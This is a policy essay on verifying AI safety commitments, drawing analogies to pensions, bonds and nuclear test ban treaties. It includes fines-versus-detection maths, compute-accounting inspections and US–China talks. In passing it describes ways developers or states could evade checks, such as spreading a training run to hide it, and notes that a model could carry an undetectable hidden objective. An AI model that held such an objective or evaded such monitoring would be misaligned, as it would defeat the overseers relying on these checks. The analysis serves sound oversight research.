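A delayed start also makes an unwelcome promise easier to accept. In *Future lock-in*, Rogers and Bazerman (2008) report four experiments on choices that people think they should make but don't want to. In one, participants read about a law that would raise the price of petrol to cut its use. Those told it would start in a few years supported it more than those told it would start as soon as possible. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Help People Do the Right Thing* adds that the experiments had more than 900 participants and found the same pattern for a policy that would reduce overfishing but make fish more expensive. Rogers attributes the difference to people judging distant choices by their purpose and immediate ones by their consequences for themselves.

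The participants gave opinions on imaginary laws, so the experiments don't show how legislators vote or whether firms comply. There is also reason to expect the support to fade as the date approaches. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) describes a model by the economist David Laibson in which people give full weight to what happens now and much less to everything later.

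Suppose a duty imposes a burden of 10 units when it begins and brings benefits of 15 units a year later, and that people count anything in the future at half its value. Years in advance, the duty seems worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 units, so they support it. On the day it begins, the burden counts in full and the duty seems worth 0.5 × 15 − 10 = −2.5 units. They now want to postpone it, although they have learned nothing new. Impatience may therefore be another reason why governments repeatedly postponed the limits on car emissions.

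Automatic payments protect savers from changing their minds later. A law can make a safety duty start automatically, but people still have to test models and fix the problems they find, and they can put off either task.

### Whether a safety promise can be counted, replaced or made up later

The table compares a pension payment with some of the duties that lawmakers want AI developers to accept.

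| Promise | Can people measure it? | Can something else replace it? | Can the company do it late? | Can a court establish a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 million into a pension fund | Yes | Yes, any other $1 million | Yes, with interest | Yes, from bank records |
| Report a serious incident within 72 hours | Yes, once someone has noticed the incident | No | Partly, since a late warning may still help | Often, if records show when staff knew |
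| Test a model for dangerous capabilities before release | The number of tests, but not easily their quality | No | No | Yes if there was no test, rarely if the test was poor |
| Train a model that has no hidden objective | No | No | Only by correcting or replacing the model | No, with existing techniques |

A company that skips a biological weapons test on one model cannot compensate by testing the next one twice, because the danger depends on what each model can do. The company also cannot compensate by paying for extra cybersecurity, which does not reduce the biological risk.

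The company also can't make up for a missed pre-release test by running it later, because the test was supposed to inform the decision to release the model. If the company runs the test a month after release and the results are bad, it can limit further harm by switching the model off, provided the model runs on its own computers. But people will already have used the model for a month, and if the company has published the weights, it can't recall them.

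Some safety duties can be met late. A company can publish a missing safety framework in March instead of January without much harm, provided nothing went wrong in between. Late payments can also do lasting damage, since interest paid in June does not fully compensate a pensioner who lost her home in May. The difference is that most late payments can be made good with a sum both sides can calculate.

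### What insiders know and what a court can establish

Economists who study contracts distinguish between what the parties can observe and what a court can verify. Both parties may know that one of them broke a promise and still be unable to prove it in court. "Verifiable" has a narrower meaning here than in "verification capacity", because an auditor can reasonably be confident of something that would not persuade a judge.

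Suppose a developer promises to test its models thoroughly, but an outside evaluator in its offices sees the staff rush through the tests before a launch. She and the staff know the work was careless. In court, the developer produces a log of 400 completed tests and an expert who testifies that the testing was thorough. The judge has no agreed definition of "thorough" and may well rule for the developer.

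Concern for its reputation can lead a company to keep some promises that courts can't enforce. If an embedded evaluator is free to publish what she saw, customers may leave and regulators may ask questions, which is a good reason to care about her publication rights. But companies sometimes decide to accept the damage to their reputation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford points out that a company can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it likes with few immediate consequences. His example is Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons and withdrew the promise in 2025. The change was public, as was Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause, but a public statement of policy rarely gives anyone a contract to enforce.

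Wildeford also suggests how such promises could gain legal force. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often consider what careful companies in the same industry do. If most developers test for biological risks because they promised to, a developer that doesn't may find it harder to defend itself. The argument is plausible, but an injured person would still have to show that the missing precaution led to the harm.

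A legislature can make a breach easier to prove by defining the duty more precisely. Instead of requiring thorough testing, it could require 400 named tests with ten attempts at each and a complete log, so that a court could count any missing attempts.

### Effort moves to whatever the law measures

Exact duties have a drawback, which *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains with a model of a worker who has several tasks. The employer can measure some tasks well and others badly. If it pays only for measured results, the worker spends less time on everything else. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for example, may get higher scores but less curious students. An employer can therefore be right to pay a fixed wage even when it can measure part of the job well and workers respond strongly to incentives.

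Suppose a safety team has 100 hours to examine a model. It can run scripted tests, which leave a countable record, or search freely for problems nobody has thought of, which leaves no such record. Assume that h hours of either activity uncover √h serious flaws, so returns diminish, and that the two find different flaws.

| Hours on scripted tests | Hours on free search | Flaws from scripts | Flaws from free search | Total |
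|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 |

A law that punishes companies only for failing to run scripted tests may push the team from the first row to the second. The team then finds more flaws through scripted tests but fewer in total, so a regulator who looks only at the scripted tests sees an improvement.

This argument is strongest for companies that already test well. A careless developer that would otherwise spend only ten hours on each activity would find about 6.3 flaws, and a law that pushed it to run 90 hours of scripted tests would double that number. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak incentives likewise depends on workers doing some of the unmeasured work without extra pay.

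They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to some workers and the rest to others. A developer could do this by giving free search to a separate team with its own budget and not judging that team by the number of tests it runs. A law could require the budget, which an auditor can check, without prescribing how the team searches.

Even a measure that companies can't distort may not show whether the duty achieves its purpose. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that someone might prove that a company trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations. People would still need a separate analysis to find out whether the limit made the model safer. A pension fund has less of this problem, because the money it measures is also what it needs.

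### How large a penalty would have to be

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if breaking it costs more than it brings in. If g is the gain from a breach, p the probability that someone detects and proves it, and f the penalty, the law deters the breach when

p × f ≥ g.

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping a safety test and releasing its model early. To deter this, the penalty has to be at least $62.5 million if the probability of detection is 80%, and at least $1 billion if it is 5%. By the same calculation, the $1 million limit on a first fine in Illinois deters violations that gain a developer up to $800,000 when detection is 80% likely, but only up to $50,000 when it is 5% likely.

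In theory a legislature could therefore make up for poor verification with enormous fines, but one obstacle is that companies have limited assets. A start-up with $200 million can't lose more than that, so at a 5% risk of detection it expects to lose at most $10 million by cheating, which is less than the $50 million gain. The largest developers could pay a $1 billion fine, but they also stand to gain more. If an early release is worth $600 million, as in the example of the developer earning $100 million a month, the fine would have to be $12 billion to deter cheating at the same risk of detection.

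Mistaken punishments also weaken deterrence. Suppose 2% of companies that comply are punished by mistake. A company deciding whether to cheat then compares a 5% chance of punishment if it cheats with a 2% chance if it complies, so only the difference of three percentage points deters it. If q is the chance of a mistaken punishment, the condition becomes (p − q) × f ≥ g.

| Chance of detecting a breach | Penalty needed with no mistakes | Penalty needed with 2% mistakes | Average cost of mistakes to a company that complies |
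|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $62.5 million | $64 million | $1.3 million |
| 5% | $1 billion | $1.67 billion | $33 million |

Mistakes hardly matter when detection is good, but when it is poor, an honest developer faces an average loss of $33 million, which may be more than compliance costs. Some honest firms might leave the market, and judges would probably demand very strong proof before imposing such a fine. That higher standard of proof would push the chance of punishing a real breach below 5% and raise the necessary penalty again.

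Better verification avoids this spiral. Raising the detection rate from 5% to 80% cuts the necessary fine to a sixteenth, which is a strong financial argument for funding auditors and whistleblower protection. Neither will expose a hidden objective that the company's own engineers can't detect, though a larger fine may make the company more cautious about releasing the model.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

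A promise to spend resources on safety is between a promise to pay and a promise to achieve a safety result. For example, in July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Baker and colleagues cite this report as evidence that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of their commitments to invest in safety.

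Computing power has some of the advantages of money. People can count it in chip-hours, hours on identical chips are interchangeable, and a company can supply missed hours later. But OpenAI's announcement left out the terms needed to work out how much it owed at any given time. Suppose the chips it had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 million chip-hours a year. On one reading, the team would get a fifth of those hours each year, or 20 million. On another, it would get a fifth of one year's supply spread over four years, or 5 million a year. After ten months, the team should have received about 17 million hours on the first reading and about 4 million on the second. If OpenAI planned to supply most of the computing in the last year, it might have owed almost nothing by then.

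A better promise would have stated a number of chip-hours for each quarter and let an outside accountant examine the allocation records. Missed hours could have carried over with 10% added, like interest. The promise would also have needed to define which work counts, because some research makes a model both safer and easier to sell, and a company could relabel product development as safety research.

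Even a perfectly drafted pledge would only have secured the computing, and researchers might use all of it and fail to solve the problem. Computing time provided late may also be worth less than time provided early, since research finished after a dangerous model has been trained can't inform the decision to train it. A resource pledge is still useful because a lack of computing can stop good research, and people can verify the supply of computing much sooner than the safety of a model.

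### When financial promises fail

Promises to pay a specific amount also get broken. In 2011 New Jersey passed a law to phase in full contributions to its public employees' pension funds, with the state's payment rising by a seventh of the full amount each year for seven years. For the 2015 budget year the schedule required about $2.25 billion, but the state paid $681 million. Unions sued, and the state's Supreme Court ruled that the law could not create an enforceable debt, because the state constitution restricts long-term borrowing without voters' approval.

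New Jersey's pension promise had a clear unit and a fixed timetable, but it failed because each payment needed a new decision by politicians who had other uses for the money. Still, anyone could calculate the shortfall of about $1.57 billion. Actuaries add missed contributions and lost investment returns to what the state has to pay later, and New Jersey returned to full contributions in its 2022 budget year. If a developer skips a safety test for three years, nobody can calculate an amount of later testing that would make up for it.

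Accounting fraud is a more direct challenge to the contrast, because it falsifies the measurements themselves. In 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of everyday costs as investments, which made its profits look much larger. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Investors had relied on precise figures that were false, so a number in a financial report is not necessarily better evidence than a statement in a safety framework. Even so, WorldCom's internal auditors could trace the false entries through its books and compare them with payments to other companies. If an AI company claims its staff ran a safety test that they never ran, no other company has records that could expose the lie.

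### Bonds, insurance and escrow

Governments have long used money to back promises about safety and the environment. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post a bond before they open a surface mine, so that the state can restore the land if they don't. Regulators release the bond in stages as the company fills in the pit and replants it. A bond protects the public only if the money is out of the company's reach, but some states let large companies promise to pay from their own assets instead of providing outside security. When several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion of such promises outstanding.

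An AI bond could work similarly. Suppose a start-up has to deposit $200 million before it releases a powerful model, and the government returns the money after two years unless someone proves a breach. The government can collect even if the start-up has spent everything else, but the deposit doesn't make a breach easier to prove. If the chance of proving a breach is 80%, the deposit deters breaches worth up to $160 million to the start-up. If the chance is 5%, it deters only those worth up to $10 million.

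The law could shift the burden of proof to the company by returning the deposit only when an auditor confirms compliance. At an interest rate of 8%, a $200 million deposit costs $16 million a year, so the company would have a reason to help auditors work quickly. This could suit a duty to run tests or secure a data centre. But if no technique can check a duty, an honest auditor could never release the money, and a company that complied would be treated no better than one that cheated.

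Insurance can improve verification if insurers know what to look for. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and its engineers could examine the metal and test the pressure. An insurer of AI developers could likewise demand good security and charge less to firms that have it. But if the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it has to charge both the same price, so the careful developer gets no discount for its extra effort.

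Insurance also spreads losses that would bankrupt a single company. Owners of American nuclear power plants buy private insurance, and if an accident caused more damage than it covers, they would all have to contribute to a shared fund, for a total of about $16 billion. Eight AI developers could reach the same sum if each pledged up to $2 billion. Each would then have a financial interest in its rivals' safety and might support common audits, but they would also share an interest in disputing claims.

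In escrow, a neutral third party holds something, usually money, until an agreed condition is met. For AI, escrow may be more useful for holding evidence. A developer could deposit a sealed copy of each model with its training logs and test results. If a later technique revealed a breach, a bond that had not yet expired could pay the penalty. The stored weights would attract thieves, so it would be safer for the developer to keep them and deposit only a digital fingerprint, which would reveal any later change. The law would then have to treat deleting the model as a breach, because a developer could otherwise delete it to hide a violation.

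These arrangements can make a company pay for a proven breach, and escrow may allow somebody to prove a breach that was undetectable when it happened. But the payment can't provide the safety that was promised, just as the damages over nuclear waste left the spent fuel at the power plants. A $1 billion bond could pay to rebuild damaged property. If the same incident killed 50 people, the bond could support their families. It could have saved those people only by deterring the company beforehand, which would have required a realistic chance that somebody would prove the breach.

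## Treaties agreed before they could be verified

A court can fine an AI developer that breaks an Illinois rule, but no court can force the United States or China to obey an arms treaty. Most arms treaties also allow members to leave. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, for example, lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Other members can respond to a breach by imposing sanctions or leaving, but only if they find out about it.

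An undetected breach can also be decisive. Suppose a government gains 10 units from a treaty if its rival complies, and loses 90 if the rival cheats in secret and gets a weapon that nobody else has. Joining makes sense only if the chance of secret cheating is below 10%, because at 10% the expected gain (0.9 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 90). If the government would lose only 10 units from secret cheating, it could join even if the chance of cheating were almost 50%.

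Paul Nitze, a senior American arms negotiator, gave the Senate a similar standard in 1988. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant breach in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. A treaty can meet that standard even if small breaches go unnoticed. Governments that wanted to limit nuclear tests had to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and they chose differently in 1963, 1974 and 1996.

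### Banning only the tests that others could detect

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far from the test site. An underground explosion traps most of its debris, and its seismic waves can resemble those of an earthquake. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and proposed a network of about 170 monitoring stations on land and 10 on ships. They expected it to identify most explosions down to about 5 kilotons (5,000 tonnes of TNT). After further tests later that year, American scientists concluded that small explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought.

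Inspectors could have visited the sites of suspicious tremors, but by early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven visits a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The two countries and Britain therefore left underground tests out of the treaty they signed on 5 August 1963, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty entered into force on 10 October. It provides for no inspections, so each country watches the others with its own aircraft, satellites and sensors.

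The health benefit came quickly. A United Nations scientific committee estimated in 2000 that the average person's yearly radiation dose from atmospheric tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and later fell to about 0.005. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The drawback of the Partial Test Ban Treaty was that the arms race continued through underground tests. The Soviet Union kept testing new warheads this way until 1990 and the United States until 1992. With less fallout to worry about, the public also put less pressure on governments to ban the remaining tests.

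### A limit that took sixteen years to enter into force

On 3 July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both governments said in 1976 that they would respect the limit, but the treaty did not enter into force until 11 December 1990.

The main difficulty was measuring an explosion's yield, the energy it releases, from another continent. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put the uncertainty at about a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test might look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. One reason was that the rock at the main Soviet site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test produced a stronger signal than an American test of the same size.

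Under the 1974 terms, the two countries would exchange geological data and calibration test results, but only when they ratified the treaty. American doubts about verification delayed ratification, which kept the Americans from getting the data that would have improved verification. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but the Office of Technology Assessment found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

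In 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site. They placed a cable near the explosion and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. In June 1990 the governments agreed on new terms that allow these measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons and inspections for tests planned above 35 kilotons.

The improvement in accuracy would make violations much easier to detect. Suppose the United States alleges a violation only when its estimate is above the range that a legal test would produce 95% of the time. With an uncertainty of a factor of two, the estimate has to exceed 300 kilotons, and a real 200-kiloton test would lead to an accusation only about 13% of the time. American officials expected the cable to be accurate to within about 30%, which would lower the threshold to 195 kilotons and raise the chance of an accusation for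 the same test to about 57%.

Signing early ended the largest tests fourteen years before the treaty came into force. But the two governments spent much of that time arguing over cheating that had probably not happened, and both could still test weapons about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

### A monitoring network for a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. In 2025 it still lacked nine of those ratifications, including those of the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

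The signatories began building the monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. They have completed about nine-tenths of the planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations record seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The US National Research Council concluded in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) that the seismic stations could detect explosions well below 1 kiloton anywhere in the world, unless the tester muffled the explosion, for instance in a large cavity. North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, had a yield below 1 kiloton, and more than 20 stations recorded it even though the network was incomplete. A station in northern Canada later detected traces of radioactive xenon.

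Governments can therefore judge the network by its record before they decide whether to ratify. But members have to pay for it every year, even though they can't demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. In 2020 the US State Department accused Russia of experiments with a small nuclear yield, and nobody could send inspectors to check.

### What inspectors could observe in AI

Instruments can detect an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but an AI training run sends no comparable signal across a border. Most proposals for verifying limits on AI therefore depend on access to buildings, chips or people. Inspectors can count chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones that few companies can make.

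Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a country used its declared computing as it claims, which includes confirming that a model came from the declared training run and has the properties the rules require. They also have to check that the country has no undeclared computing, in known data centres or hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do both tasks alone.

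| Layer | What inspectors observe | What it can show | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chips keep of their own activity | Which model, code and data the chips ran | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that chips send each other | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Analysis methods and secure devices still needed |
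| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Sensors and computers that both sides trust still needed |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Any kind of breach | Usable soon, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | How staff answer questions | Contradictions in a country's account | Usable soon, but some people lie well |
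| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks and human sources | Any kind of breach, including hidden data centres | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The sensor layer relies on compute accounting, the part of an AAL-3 audit that compares capacity with declared work. A data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or roughly 10% of that capacity, and inspectors could probably notice a gap of that size. But a cheater could spread the run over a year, using only about 0.8% of the capacity. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the computing all year.

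Inspectors also have to make sure that the declared work is genuine. One method is to repeat a sample of it on computers that both countries trust and compare the results. Each country will fear that the other might copy its models, so the computers need strong physical security. Chips may give slightly different results when they repeat the same task, so inspectors need a way to distinguish this from a false declaration.

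Whistleblower programmes depend heavily on how many people know about a secret project. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. These programmes could become weaker if AI agents take over work that now requires staff.

All this access, much of which an AAL-4 audit would also need, creates risks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose secrets and concentrate power, especially if the device that monitors a chip can also switch it off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

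### How soon the methods could be ready

Inspectors could start with the simplest methods at once, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Their estimates, which assume strong political support, vary widely:

- **Immediately:** inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed.
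- **With minor changes to existing technology:** they could restrict how fast groups of chips exchange data with each other. A group of 128 chips could still send text to customers through a slow connection, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed to train a model with other groups.
- **In less than two years:** engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor that sits beside an existing AI chip, records what the chip does and resists tampering.
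- **In a few years:** developers could probably train models of the current kind to refuse to help anyone break an agreement. For much more capable models this could be extremely difficult.

Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of the other methods to need years of research. One of these methods would verify a chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers in known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from another machine.

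Giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing verification technology. A government that does not trust location data from chips can accept an inspector's count instead, if the other government lets the inspector in. The timetable for verification therefore depends on politics as much as on engineering.

However, giving inspectors access can't make up for not knowing how to test models adequately. Scher and Thiergart note that even if inspectors could prove they had tested the right model in complete security, the tests might not reveal the properties that matter.

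### A draft agreement that begins with inspectors

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the Illinois threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban would have covered some models openly released in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1.

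In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign the agreement they propose, so they suggest reaching it in stages. Measures for transparency and building confidence would come first, with more demanding steps added as political support grows. Technical capacity matters more for deciding when to relax the rules.

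| Step | What it waits for |
|---|---|
| Transparency and confidence-building | Willingness to take low-cost steps |
| Costlier steps, then the full limits with inspectors at the chips | More political support |
| Fewer inspections and wider permitted use of chips | Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips |
| An end to the limits | Possibly years of success in alignment research, agreement on methods that work, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project |

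Most phased laws start with a light duty and make it stricter as checking improves. Here governments would set the strictest limits while checks are crudest, and could loosen them as technology improves.

To apply the limits, the coalition would first locate existing chips, using company reports, supply chain records, intelligence and short-notice inspections. It would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speed used in the earlier examples, 16 such chips would pass 10²² operations, the level that requires approval, in about 18 days. They would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴, but five groups of 16 working together could reach it in a year.

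Better algorithms would weaken this limit, as they do the thresholds in domestic law. Scher and colleagues expect the computing power needed for a given task to fall by two-thirds each year if research continues, so after two years fewer than two of the same chips could do what 16 do today. They therefore also want to restrict research on more capable AI, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Such restrictions are harder to verify than a count of chips, because inspectors would have to find out what thousands of researchers are working on. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to do this.

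### Talks between the United States and China

In July 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has since let in, and for companies to coordinate the pace of progress. He also called for countries to cooperate, which only governments can do.

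The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI that month as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further exchange. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American government promised the exchange "by November" and the Chinese government "in November".

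The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 later gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue begins"). Whether officials met that day is still unconfirmed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An officer who approves a computer's list of targets after three seconds is arguably "involved", so even an inspector in the room might not know whether the country had kept its promise.

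The incident channel would be easier to put into practice, though it also needs preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which reports to share. California gives developers up to 15 days to report most incidents, so a channel that relied on such reports could deliver a warning two weeks late.

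玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed similar details for the November meeting in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"). It wanted the two countries to settle what counts as a serious risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to report. It also argued that without reports, nobody can collect the cases needed to understand how such risks develop. An agreement on reporting could therefore improve the ability to verify compliance before any limits exist.

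A treaty limiting AI development looks unlikely any time soon. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that would restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* ("Trump opposes global AI regulation at APEC summit"). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the United States and China still disagree over American export controls on AI chips. A treaty would probably require them to count each other's chips.

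The US and China may find it easier to agree on tests before release. Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") that the governments turn to what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent also expected officials to exchange good practices for testing advanced models. The two countries could compare methods without showing each other their models.

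### Whether limits should wait for verification

Governments that want verification first fear that they would stop while a rival continued in secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Under a treaty that nobody could verify, the United States might lose its lead the same way without knowing it was pausing alone. Poor verification can also lead to accusations that harm a country that complies, as probably happened with the 150-kiloton limit.

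On this view, governments should follow the example of the test ban network and build the means of checking compliance before they commit. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and attempts to defeat the proposed devices, so that governments can choose from tested methods when they need them. A crisis could create the political will for a treaty within weeks, but developing a reliable network tap would take longer.

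The case for starting with imperfect limits is that verification may become harder later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive checks. Governments probably don't run large secret data centres yet, but a government that expects limits in five years has time to build one.

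Negotiation takes time too. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the START treaty on nuclear weapons, signed in 1991, followed nine years of intermittent talks. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold every year, it would be almost 20,000 times smaller after nine years. A treaty designed for today's large data centres could be useless by the time countries signed it.

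This is a strong argument for starting early, but it doesn't show that a ban on large training runs would work now. In 1963 each country could detect atmospheric tests without entering the other's territory, and a single secret test was unlikely to decide the arms race. A secret training run would be harder to detect from outside and might matter far more. Crude inspections could partly make up for this if both governments gave inspectors continuous access to their chips, but neither has offered to.

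A register of AI chips, with inspectors counting them at declared data centres, requires much less trust. If China hid some of its chips, the United States would have revealed the size of its data centres but would not have stopped training its own models. In the earlier example's terms, it would lose closer to 10 units than 90 from secret cheating, so it could accept a much higher chance of being deceived. The register would give later inspectors a starting count, though it would not slow anyone down by itself. Chips that nobody records now will be harder to find when a limit begins.
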